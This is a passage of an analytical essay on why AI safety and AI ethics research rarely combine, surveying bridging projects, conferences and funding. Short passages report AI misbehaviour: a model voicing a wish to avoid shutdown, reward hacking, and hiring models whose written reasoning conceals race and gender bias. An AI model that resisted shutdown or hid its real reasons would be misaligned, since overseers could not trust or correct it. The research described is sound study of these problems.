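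Experiments with people have given mixed results. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) cite one experiment in which loosely connected groups discovered more advanced technologies than groups whose members saw every innovation, and another in which poorly connected groups did worse. They also describe a model in which moderate distrust between two groups improves learning and strong distrust harms it.

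Disagreement also has to end eventually. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that either limited contact or extreme beliefs can preserve a useful variety of approaches, but that a community with both never settles on the truth. Safety and ethics may well have both, since most researchers co-author papers within their own field and some hold very firm views about AI risk.

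Separate fields can catch each other's errors only if somebody reads across them. Suppose each field would miss 30% of the flaws in a safeguard, and the two would miss them independently. If researchers in both fields examined every safeguard, they would miss only 9% of the flaws (0.3 × 0.3). If researchers in the second field examined only a tenth of the safeguards, the figure would be

$$0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.09 = 27.9\%,$$

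which is hardly better than having one field. Since most papers in each field never refer to the other, the second case is probably closer to the truth.

Researchers who don't read across fields also reinvent methods. Bo and colleagues discuss "uplift" studies, which use randomised trials to measure how much AI improves people's abilities. The researchers who run these studies admit that realistic tasks are hard to design, but they rarely draw on the work of social scientists and human–computer interaction researchers, who have worked on the same problem.

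### Absorption, co-optation and human-washing

Unequal funding could tilt joint work towards safety. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that even at a conference for both fields, "the safety groups have money and presence". One interviewee lost a grant and had to give up a study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. These are two people's estimates, and experiments on the largest models cost far more. But if Ben and the engineer ran short of money, they would probably save more by dropping the interviews than by dropping the model analysis, and they would then be left with an ordinary safety paper with a paragraph about job applicants.

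They might instead keep a token version of the interviews. Bo and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for superficially including human subjects in a way that makes research look valid when it isn't. For example, a team might show a finished safeguard to twelve colleagues, ask whether it seems helpful, and report that it tested the safeguard with users. Bo and colleagues worry that this will become common if reviewers treat studies with people as an item on a checklist.

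Human-washing concerns a method, so a fairness researcher could do it without borrowing anything from safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a broader danger, superficial co-optation, in which people invoke the other field's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities. A company could do this by calling a model "fair and safe" without running any studies.

Nobody seems to have measured how common either practice is. The wording of safety papers has become more like that of ethics papers, which could mean that safety researchers are co-opting ethics or that they are really interested in it. If safety were absorbing ethics, we would expect ethics papers to have changed more.

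Keeping the fields apart wouldn't prevent co-optation, because a safety team can borrow the word "fairness" without meeting a fairness researcher. Exposing co-optation also takes some knowledge of both fields. An expert in interviews would see that twelve colleagues were a poor sample, but might not realise that the safeguard would have been the same whatever the colleagues said.

That knowledge needn't take two years to acquire. Bo and colleagues want researchers to understand the established methods of neighbouring fields, but they don't want every researcher to run studies with people. Three months of study in a ten-year career would put the break-even value at only 1.03. Many specialists with this much knowledge could probably prevent more human-washing than a few hybrid researchers.

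### Sociotechnical safety and other labels

The shortage would matter less if hybrid work were already common under other names, such as "sociotechnical safety", which aims to bring social science into AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh associate the term with Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's 2023 *Science* article, *AI safety on whose terms?* They left such work out of their sample because the term is unclear. But they suspect that calls for a sociotechnical approach explain why more safety papers than ethics papers discuss both fields' concerns without integrating them deeply.

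Pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI systems reflect the values of many groups, is a more plausible example of hybrid work, because it can apply safety methods to the question of whose values count. But a researcher who only averaged the ratings of several groups would avoid that question. Some ethics researchers doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target.

Technical AI governance is harder to classify. It develops tools for overseeing AI, such as methods for auditing models, and Bo and colleagues describe it as one way AI safety broadened after critics accused the field of neglecting society. Researchers don't need fairness research to check how much computing power a developer has used, but they would need both fields to audit a model for both dangerous abilities and unequal error rates.

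A simple test of whether a paper is a hybrid is to delete every mention of the other field and ask whether its methods or results would have to change. If they wouldn't, the researchers have only relabelled their work. By this test, all three labels probably cover some hybrid papers and many ordinary ones, so the labels are weak evidence that the shortage is an illusion.

Vague labels can help specialists cooperate. Wang argues that "AI safety" is a boundary object, a term that communities can share while defining it differently. A US executive order covered civil rights, job losses and biological threats under that label. But Wang warns that a shared term can hide a conflict. When officials defend limits on chip exports to China as AI safety, they make it harder to ask whether rising tension between the two countries increases the danger.

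### Whether researchers choose to specialise

Good reasons to specialise can explain the shortage only if they affect what researchers do. Bo and colleagues asked respondents how often they did various kinds of research with people and how much they would like to. In every discipline, respondents wanted to do more than they did. Researchers who had specialised because they thought it best would be less likely to report such a gap. This is only modest evidence against this explanation, since respondents can express a wish in a survey without having to act on it, and research with people isn't the same as hybrid work.

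This explanation is also hard to separate from the others, because obstacles can make specialising sensible. If learning a second field takes two years, a researcher whose hybrid work would be worth 1.2 times as much per year is right not to retrain. If a joint doctoral programme cut the time to one year, the break-even value would fall to 1.11 and retraining would make sense for the same researcher.

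## Research that joined the two fields

People were calling for the fields to work together before much joint work existed. In 2018 Seth Baum described AI experts as divided into "presentists", who worried about near-term AI, and "futurists", who worried about long-term AI. He thought the two groups had more in common with each other than with colleagues who built AI purely for its intellectual interest, and he wanted them to promote socially useful AI together. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that the division was a mistake, because decisions about present systems affect what happens later.

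In a 2020 AIES paper, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Someone who studies today's hiring software because its effects could last for decades fits neither label. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. The people who signed the 2023 open letter and those who replied to it could have reached such an agreement on marking synthetic media, but they didn't.

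The projects below seem to have started from particular problems, and it is hard to find any project that began because of one of these four papers.

### Rereading a safety agenda through real accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe matched problems from the 2016 agenda to real cases. For safe exploration they used two fatal car crashes in which a safeguard existed but people didn't use it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at her phone. A safety researcher might call this "absent supervision" and recommend a second check, which Uber already had. Managers could review how operators behaved and warn them, but they rarely did. In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry. The driver could have overridden the system at any time,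 a property safety researchers call "safe interruptibility", but he relied on the car too much to do so.

US investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and blamed Uber's culture for the failures that contributed to it. Raji and Dobbe slightly overstate this finding when they say the investigators gave Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause.

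Raji and Dobbe's example of a negative side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations that exposed customers' private viewing records and led to a lawsuit. The 2016 agenda treats side effects as accidents that designers didn't foresee. Raji and Dobbe argue that companies sometimes know that a system will benefit them and harm other people. They also argue that some people are harmed before a system runs, such as badly paid workers who label disturbing images.

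Their example for scalable oversight was an IBM Watson tool for cancer treatment, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the tool from learning from patient records, so it used guidelines and published studies. Regulators then approved a new drug after tests on 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

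Some of these matches are loose. Uber's car wasn't trying out risky actions to learn, as the robot with the wet mop was, and Watson's trouble had as much to do with its training material as with the cost of supervision. One chosen case per problem can show that safeguards do fail for organisational reasons, but not how often. Safety researchers need to know that such failures happen and would be unlikely to learn it from a simulation.

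Both authors worked at the AI Now Institute, which is on the ethics side, but they had technical skills. Raji had audited facial recognition systems, and Dobbe had a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences. They wrote the paper for a workshop and posted it in January 2024, although its references suggest they wrote it around 2020. There is little evidence of how it was received. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites it, but that is an earlier paper by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who were already trying to connect the fields.

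Dobbe continued this work in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which responds to the International AI Safety Report from the standpoint of system safety, an engineering tradition that studies whole organisations as well as machines. He now has a tenured post at Delft University of Technology, so this line of work didn't end his career.

Raji was later the lead author on the 2022 paper about the failures of deployed AI systems, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite as an example of radical confrontation. This makes the counts of papers harder to interpret, because the same person can write a paper that joins the fields and another that attacks one of them.

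### A plan to train students in clinics

Andrus and colleagues, who applied the five errors of abstraction to AI safety, also compared safety and fair machine learning with a third subfield, human-in-the-loop autonomy. Its researchers design robots, vehicles and power networks that operate around people, and their concern is accidents. For instance, a self-driving car changing lanes might plan around what other drivers will probably do, with a separate safety check that takes over if they do something else.

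Andrus and colleagues proposed that graduate students in AI train in clinics, as doctors and some lawyers do. Students would work with real clients for long periods under a professor's supervision. They would learn to decide what a technical model should include and to explain that decision to the people it affects. The proposal focused on graduate students because they teach undergraduates, advance new research areas and often become managers at technology companies. In such a clinic, Ana could have worked with the tenants' association as part of her doctorate. Andrus and colleagues left the design of the clinics for later work.

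The five authors worked in electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the Partnership on AI and at a Harvard centre that studies the internet. Four of them then wrote the comparison of the fields by Dean and colleagues, and later worked with others to propose "reward reports", which document what a learning system appears to be optimising for. These reports are the collaboration's most usable product, and researchers outside the group soon recommended them.

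### Presenting AI agents to fairness researchers

Those researchers were Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, who brought a safety topic to FAccT. They wanted fairness researchers to prepare for AI systems that act with less and less human supervision. They didn't draw a line between agents and other software. Instead they listed four characteristics that make a system more of an agent:

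- **Underspecification:** people give it a goal without saying how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** it affects the world without a person approving each action.
- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

A search engine ranks low on these measures when a student uses it for a literature review, because she still has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the text. A system that produces the whole review from a topic ranks higher. A factory robot can work alone all day and still have little agency in this sense, because it follows fixed procedures inside the factory.

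Chan and colleagues translate safety concerns for FAccT readers by starting with harms those readers already studied, such as a rent-setting algorithm that may have raised housing costs across the United States, and with the power of the companies that own such systems. They then describe how people might gradually hand important decisions to machines that they can't correct. After that, they discuss reward hacking and "instrumental goals", such as acquiring money, that would help a system achieve almost anything else. In one experiment, further training made a language model more likely to express a wish for wealth or for avoiding shutdown, but they warn that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

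Many FAccT readers would object that calling software an agent excuses the people who built it. Chan and colleagues reply that the law can hold an employer liable for harm done by a carelessly hired employee, even though the employee is plainly an agent. This shows that agency and responsibility are compatible, but the public or a company's lawyers may still treat the software's agency as an excuse for its builders. Another objection is that preparing for such systems makes them seem inevitable. Chan and colleagues answer that a person can campaign to ban a technology and still study how to limit the damage if the campaign fails.

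They offer no way to measure agency, so nobody can yet test their claim that harm increases with it. Their forecast that companies would deploy more agentic systems despite the failures has held up better. By June 2026, enough of these systems were in use for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which cites their paper, to study how developers supervise software agents.

The team had 22 authors, most of them in Montreal or Cambridge, including David Krueger, a safety researcher, and Umang Bhatt, who has published on explaining AI decisions to the people affected. Another author worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as Ó hÉigeartaigh did, so the earlier calls for cooperation may have had some influence after all. Alan Chan, the lead author, received funding from Open Philanthropy and another organisation close to effective altruism. A UK research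 council and charities supported other authors. Chan published another FAccT paper the next year, on how to keep track of AI agents.

### Existential risk from an accumulation of smaller harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, tried to connect the fields on existential risk, where they seem furthest apart. Most writers on the subject imagine a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a superintelligent machine taking control. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. AI ethics researchers already study most of these smaller harms.

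She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fabricated video has made people doubt whatever they see. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

A simple model helps to show what the argument depends on. Suppose society's resilience starts at 100, and that each year AI harms reduce it by $d$ while repairs restore $r$. After $t$ years it is

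$$R_t = 100 - (d - r)t.$$

If yearly damage $d$ is 6 points and yearly repair $r$ is 4, resilience falls by 2 points a year. A blackout that does 60 points of damage would be survivable at first but would cause collapse after 20 years. If repair kept pace with damage, the same blackout would never cause collapse. The hypothesis therefore depends on damage exceeding repair for a long time. Kasirzadeh does not estimate either rate and recommends computer simulations as a next step.

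She addresses the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. She cites COVID-19, which shows how quickly disruption can spread. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is poor evidence that such damage would be permanent. The attack on the power grids would also be a catastrophe in itself, which makes the scenario less gradual than the hypothesis suggests.

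The proposal could still ease the conflict over priorities, because if it is right, someone studying surveillance is also studying existential risk. Some ethics researchers may not welcome the idea, since it could imply that surveillance matters mainly because it might lead to something worse. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, wrote the paper alone, and *Philosophical Studies* accepted it. Her 2026 paper with Gyevnár builds on it but still lists a common framework for present and future harms as an open problem.

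### A language model trained on public principles

The first of the technical projects built on Constitutional AI, an AI safety method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. In this method, a language model judges possible answers against a list of written principles, and developers use these judgements to train it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if the public wrote the principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), they collected suggestions about how AI should behave, put them to a vote, used the results to select some, rewrote those as principles, and then trained and tested a model.

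About 1,000 American adults took part on Polis, a website for group discussion. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote, and it can score each statement by

$$\prod_g p_g,$$

where $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ that agrees. Suppose there are 700 people in one group and 300 in the other. A statement with the support of 95% of the first group and 30% of the second has 75.5% support overall but scores only 0.29. One that 75% of each group supports has slightly less support overall but scores 0.56. The score therefore favours statements that both groups accept.

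About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI usable for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and compared the two models.

To measure social bias, they used a set of questions that often don't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people is bad with computers. If a model correctly says it can't tell in a share $a$ of these cases, and a share $b$ of its other answers match a stereotype, its bias score is

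$$(1 - a)(2b - 1).$$

A model that declines to guess 80% of the time and follows the stereotype in three-quarters of its guesses scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The model trained on the public's principles had lower bias than the other model in all nine social categories, including age, disability and race. It did as well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that any particular public principle reduced the bias. The two constitutions differed in many ways, and *C3AI* points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle.

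FAccT published the paper, and legal scholars have also taken an interest in it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the public model as a step towards more democratic alignment but objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The Polis score partly addresses this objection, because a large group can't outvote a smaller one, but it protects only groups that vote differently. For example, a hundred disabled participants split evenly between the two opinion groups would have very little influence on which statements succeeded. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), which also cites the project, tries to combine public wishes with expert knowledge.

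Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the public consultation, and Thomas Liao of Anthropic trained the models. People from both organisations designed the study and turned the public's statements into principles, so they worked together most closely where the consultation's results had to be made usable for training. Huang later joined Anthropic and led a study of the values its models express in conversation.

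### Removing gender cues from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how to stop a model from relying on the wrong information when the training data can't show it which information is wrong. Their test case was a fairness research dataset of online biographies, which other researchers had presented at the FAT* conference in 2019 to study gender bias.

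They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the answer perfectly, so the classifier had no reason to learn anything about the jobs. They then corrected it in four steps:

1. They broke the language model's internal activity down into many separate features, most of which a person could interpret. One might respond to "she" and "her", for example, and another to words about hospitals.
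2. They estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's output $m$. If a feature has strength $f$, turning it off changes the output by roughly $-f \, \partial m / \partial f$. With a strength of 2 and a slope of 0.5, for example, the output falls by 1.
3. A person looked at the most influential features and judged which ones had nothing to do with the job.
4. They switched those features off and, in one version, retrained the classifier.

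They tested the results on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The figures below are rounded and are for the smallest model.

| Classifier | Correct on profession | Answers that matched gender | Correct for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 87% | 24% |
| Gender features off | 89% | 54% | 76% |
| Gender features off, then retrained | 93% | 52% | 89% |
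| Trained on balanced data | 93% | 49% | 92% |

The third classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although its training data included no female professors or male nurses. This is useful because balanced data may not exist. But the task was easy, with only two professions, the model was small, and the method depends on somebody recognising the relevant features. That might be harder with a postcode that reveals someone's race than with a word such as "she".

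The paper is only partly hybrid. It doesn't clearly pass the paper test, because Marks and colleagues could have used a harmless cue instead of gender without changing their method. But it probably passes the result test, because fairness researchers also want to know how to remove a cue without balanced data.

Can Rager was an independent researcher, and the other authors came from Northeastern University, MIT and the Technion. Most specialised in interpretability, but Yonatan Belinkov had co-written a 2020 study that used an early version of the same kind of analysis to trace gender bias through a language model's components. Interpretability researchers took up the work quickly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) cites it, and a widely used test of interpretability methods now includes a version of the biography task. There is less evidence that fairness researchers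 have used it.

### Reducing bias in hiring decisions

A year later Marks applied interpretability to a problem that is inherently about fairness. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models which job applicants to interview. As in a classic discrimination study, the CVs were the same except for names that suggested applicants of different races or genders.

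Karvonen and Marks found that models told not to discriminate still showed bias when given details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Earlier tests had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to prevent bias. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The bias favoured Black over White applicants and women over men in every model that showed it, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some models also inferred race from the college an applicant had attended.

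For the openly available models, they could change the internal activity directly. They compared the model's activity on text associated with different groups to find a direction $u$ (of length 1) that represented race or gender. They then replaced each activity vector $x$ with

$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)u + cu,$$

where $c$ is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose men's CVs average 4 along the gender direction and women's average −2. The edit sets every applicant to 1, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell them apart, and the rest of its activity stays the same. This usually reduced the difference in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point and always kept it below 2.5. The models did nearly as well as before on a general test of knowledge.

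Equal interview rates for matching CVs are only one kind of fairness. They don't help an applicant who had fewer chances to build a good CV. An employer using a commercial model can't edit the model's internals unless the company that owns it provides a way.

This resembles Ben and the engineer's invented paper on a hiring model. It has no interviews, but it passes the paper test because it combines an audit for discrimination with an intervention inside the model. It also passes the result test. The models' written reasoning showed no sign that race or gender had affected their decisions, and Karvonen and Marks presented this separately to safety researchers as a natural example of a model whose stated reasons aren't its real ones. Anyone who hopes to supervise AI by reading its reasoning needs to know about such cases.

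Adam Karvonen had a grant from Open Philanthropy and computing time from the company Lambda. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call left out fairness, so a funder's calls don't always show what it will support. The two authors thank mostly interpretability researchers for advice, including Belinkov and Rager, and seem to have worked without a fairness specialist.

### A technical example from 2026

A more recent example is Yoon, Park and Ritter's comparison of language models with and without their safeguards. They had to remove the safeguards to find out how much these reduced the models' helpfulness to speakers of each language. Suppose a model with safeguards gives helpful answers to 80% of harmless questions in English and 60% in another language, and without safeguards the figures are 85% and 75%. The safeguards then account for 10 points of the 20-point gap, and the other 10 are there because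 the model is less capable in the other language.

Safety researchers usually remove safeguards to find out how easily an attacker could do it. This fairness study used the same technique for its control condition, and neither field had to invent a new method.

### What the projects had in common

| Project | Where it appeared | Who employed or funded the authors | Who supplied the skills |
|---|---|---|---|
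| Raji and Dobbe | Workshop | AI Now Institute | Two people with technical training |
| Andrus and colleagues | Conference on technology and society | Berkeley, Harvard, Partnership on AI | Team of five |
| Chan and colleagues | FAccT | Universities, Open Philanthropy, UK research council, charities | Team of 22 |
| Kasirzadeh | Philosophy journal | Carnegie Mellon University | One philosopher |
| Huang and colleagues | FAccT | Anthropic, Collective Intelligence Project | Team of seven from two organisations |
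| Marks and colleagues | Machine-learning conference | Northeastern, MIT, Technion | Team of six, mostly in interpretability |
| Karvonen and Marks | Preprint | Open Philanthropy, Lambda | Two interpretability researchers |

Safety money paid for more of this work than the funding explanation would predict. Open Philanthropy supported researchers on two of the seven projects, and Anthropic paid its own staff to work on a third. Researchers with a personal grant or a salary didn't need a panel to approve a project that spanned two fields, which probably helped. Ben and the engineer would have needed a grant for a single project, which gives less freedom.

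The technical projects also needed little translation between the fields, because each fairness question came with a ready-made test, such as the biographies, the stereotype questions or the matching CVs. A safety researcher could use these tests without two years of training, but this meant accepting somebody else's decision about what counts as unfair. None of the seven projects included interviews with people whom an AI system had harmed. Huang and colleagues came closest, but they consulted members of the public to write rules, not to learn about their experience of discrimination.

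The projects show that teams can replace hybrid researchers, but some team members may be hybrid researchers themselves. Deep Ganguli, who led the training and evaluation for the public constitution, had previously led a large study of attacks on language models. He also worked with three of the same colleagues on a 2023 study of discrimination in language models' decisions. He probably passes the person test. Marks may too, if two papers about gender and race count as substantial work in fairness.

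At least one author of every project went on to do related work. This is some evidence against the idea that combining the fields ruins careers, but it is also what we would expect from a list of successes, because papers that people still discuss tend to have authors who continued in the area. We can't tell from these seven papers whether there were ten attempts or several hundred. Failed attempts are much harder to find. For example, one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees had to abandon a study, and we know about it only because someone asked.

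## Organisations and venues meant to bring the fields together

Researchers had released six of those seven projects before the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in February 2025. A new organisation can still give someone like Ana a place to publish, a supervisor or a job. It is harder to show that it turns specialists into hybrid researchers, because the people most likely to join already want to work in both fields.

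### How IASEAI began and who supports it

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) grew out of the UK's AI safety summit of November 2023. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian group affiliated with the association, a steering committee led by Stuart Russell began work in May 2024, and IASEAI became a non-profit that November. Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist known for his work on AI safety. The association now has more than 2,000 members and divides its activities into community, research, policy and education.

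IASEAI's council also includes people from AI ethics. Margaret Mitchell sits on the community committee with Sasha Luccioni, her colleague at the AI company Hugging Face, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Mitchell's membership is striking because in 2023 she helped write the reply to the Future of Life Institute's open letter, and the institute now supports IASEAI. Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) recommends a grant of $1.85 million, and the institute's 2026 notice of the same title recommends another $1.95 million. Both grants are for general support rather than a particular research topic.

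People from opposite sides of a bitter public argument can therefore belong to one organisation, although serving on a committee together is much easier than writing a paper together. The old disagreement could also continue over one of the association's aims, which is to develop the technical foundations of "provably safe and ethical AI". Proving that a system is ethical requires first defining ethical behaviour precisely. Many ethics researchers would object to that step, as they do when engineers treat a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness.

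### What the two conferences offered

The first conference took place at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* describes it as free but open only to people the organisers invited based on a statement of interest or a proposed talk or poster. There were more than 40 talks, and the speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Mitchell and Kate Crawford, a prominent critic of the AI industry. The tracks covered subjects such as interpretability, alignment, safety engineering, disinformation and global coordination.

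A year later the conference moved to UNESCO's Paris headquarters and lasted three days. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended.

Accepted papers from the second conference went into formal proceedings, produced by AAAI Press, which was probably the most useful change for researchers. Proceedings of IASEAI Conference lists 58 items, including one on a way to protect privacy in language models and one on how people's wish to hand a task to a robot relates to the time they spend on it and to their well-being. Ana could list a paper in these proceedings on a job application, whereas a committee would give her little credit for an invited talk. The proceedings also matter for safety researchers, who have had no peer-reviewed conference of their own. But the venue is so new that many committees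 won't know how to rank it.

Researchers can attend a joint conference and still go only to sessions in their own field. Roytburg and Miller complain that calls for papers, including IASEAI's, tend to put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a 2026 panel on AI, human values and social norms that included talks on an index of AI and human rights, an index of AI and democratic values, and trends in AI governance. An interpretability researcher would have learned something new from that panel only if she had chosen to attend it.

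Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh apply the term "compartmentalised coexistence" to this situation as well as to papers. At a conference, they would expect parallel sessions with no exchange between them, speakers who state their community's priorities without taking hard questions, and projects in which one group handles fairness and another handles alignment. This arrangement lets groups form a coalition and address governments together without first settling their disagreements. But it does little for hybrid research, since problems that belong to both fields can end up in neither group's sessions.

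### Two participants' verdicts

The researchers Bo and colleagues interviewed valued venues like IASEAI, but some were disappointed by the 2026 conference. The governance researcher who remarked on the safety groups' money and presence was describing IASEAI. A sociotechnical researcher thought the opportunities to connect the fields were superficial and "didn't quite work this year".

These are the opinions of two people among more than 800. Interviewees had also volunteered to discuss research with human participants, so they may have been unusually sensitive to a technical bias in the programme. The first remark is consistent with the association's funding from the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for its work on catastrophic risk. To test the second, the organisers could ask all participants whether they had met a possible collaborator from the other field, and ask a year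 later whether a collaboration had followed.

The sociotechnical researcher thought social scientists also bore some responsibility and should approach the safety community rather than wait for an invitation. Another interviewee, a philosopher, thought the two communities had different methods but the same "mental structure", and found that the hard part was connecting people who wanted human-centred expertise with people who had it. Conferences should be well suited to making those connections.

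Bo and colleagues recruited survey participants mainly through IASEAI, yet the technical researchers in their sample still collaborated across disciplines less often than the sociotechnical and governance researchers. This is weak evidence that attending a joint conference doesn't remove the difference, though it might reduce it.

A comparison of people who attended with people who didn't would be misleading unless it included their earlier work. Suppose 12% of attendees publish a hybrid paper in the two years after a conference, compared with 4% of similar researchers who stayed away. The conference seems to triple the rate. But if 10% of the attendees and 4% of the others had published such a paper in the two years before it, the estimated effect is

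$$(12 - 10) - (4 - 4) = 2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Nobody has published this comparison, and it is too early to expect much from one. A doctoral student who attended the first conference in 2025 may not finish until 2029 or 2030, and becoming a hybrid researcher takes several papers.

### A joint conference that drifted towards one field

Like IASEAI, AIES began as a venue for both fields, but it is now known for ethics. Nobody seems to have decided on this change. If safety researchers find that their best readers are elsewhere, they submit fewer papers, which leaves fewer readers for the safety researchers who remain. IASEAI could become a safety conference in the same way if ethics researchers come to share the two interviewees' impressions.

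The ethics conferences AIES and FAccT still publish some work on safety topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found papers there on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, and on the mathematics of mechanistic interpretability. Their data include 833 papers from AIES and 942 from FAccT, which could be used to check whether AIES published more bridging papers than FAccT in its early years, and whether any difference later disappeared.

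The organisers of AIES still want a mixed audience. In their 2026 call, which AlgoSoc reproduces, they ask authors to make their methodological commitments explicit and to "speak meaningfully across disciplinary boundaries". AIES's *CALL FOR PAPERS (STUDENTS)* offers doctoral students travel money, mentoring from senior scholars and a chance to present their work, even if they haven't submitted a paper to the main conference. This would be a cheap way for a safety student whose supervisor knows nobody in ethics to meet people, though it would not replace a supervisor who could judge her interviews.

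A workshop can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a problem that both fields already study. Dieng (2026), in *[CFP] ICLR 2026 AFAA Workshop* invited papers on algorithmic fairness in alignment procedures and in systems that act as agents. The workshop, the sixth in a series on fairness, took place at a large machine-learning conference, so technical researchers could attend without travelling to another field's conference. A sociologist who studies hiring might have little reason to go, so such a workshop is likely to help mainly the parts of the two fields that are already close.

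### Company teams and university centres

A job can change what a researcher works on much more than a three-day meeting can. For example, Deep Ganguli, who has led Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, did both his safety and his fairness research at the company, so he didn't have to persuade a second employer that his earlier work counted.

Google DeepMind has also put specialists from both fields on one project. In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues there, including the philosopher Iason Gabriel and the technical safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, published a catalogue of the risks of language models, from discrimination to malicious use. They pointed out that methods for reducing toxic language could make models biased against marginalised groups, the problem Xu and colleagues demonstrated with GPT-2. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later adapted the catalogue's categories for their map of the two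 fields, but Kasirzadeh had also co-written the catalogue, so this is weak evidence that other people found it useful for connecting the fields.

These examples don't show whether joining a team changes what people research, because a company that wants research on both attacks and discrimination will look for people willing to do both. To find out, we would need to compare team members' publications before and after they joined with those of similar people who went to specialised teams.

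A hybrid researcher also needs resources that are split between companies, which have the models and computing power, and universities, which usually have an ethics board that can approve research with human participants. Three of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said that the lack of formal ethics review in companies and non-profits made such research difficult. One of them, a policy manager at a European non-profit, got round the problem by paying for fellowships for university students. If Ben worked at a university and the safety engineer at a company, they could divide their project the same way, with Ben doing the interviews.

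Three interviewees said that university institutions that supported exchange between disciplines had made their collaborations easier, and three said they had no such support. Affiliation with IASEAI won't necessarily make up for a lack of such support. The Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford is an affiliate, but a doctoral student there would gain more from a co-supervisor in technical safety than from the affiliation.

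Research centres in other sciences suggest that bringing people together doesn't stop those who cross fields from publishing less. Everyone in Leahey, Beckman and Stanko's study belonged to a university research centre, yet the scientists whose papers drew on many distant fields published about two fewer articles than those whose papers drew on few. The study had no comparison group of scientists outside the centres, so we can't tell whether the centres narrowed this gap.

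### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report also brings people from the two fields together, but its purpose is to summarise research for governments. Bengio chairs it. Russell and Hinton contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. So did Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who re-examined the 2016 safety agenda using real accidents, and Arvind Narayanan, who has written about both fairness and exaggerated claims for AI. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* lists Alondra Nelson as a senior adviser to the report. She co-wrote the *Science* article about whose terms should define AI safety.

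Roytburg and Miller cite this edition when they argue that major international reports concentrate on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias and fairness. By contrast, they say UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics offers good guidance on fairness but few technical solutions and nothing on long-term catastrophic risk.

Roytburg and Miller's criticism of the safety report is too strong. The 2025 edition has a section on bias, which it classes as a malfunction alongside loss of control. As Bo and colleagues mention, it also calls for better records of the harm from deepfakes and for experiments on manipulation by AI, so it isn't only about distant catastrophes. Roytburg and Miller could still be right that bias gets too little space for its importance, but that depends on priorities, on which the two fields differ.

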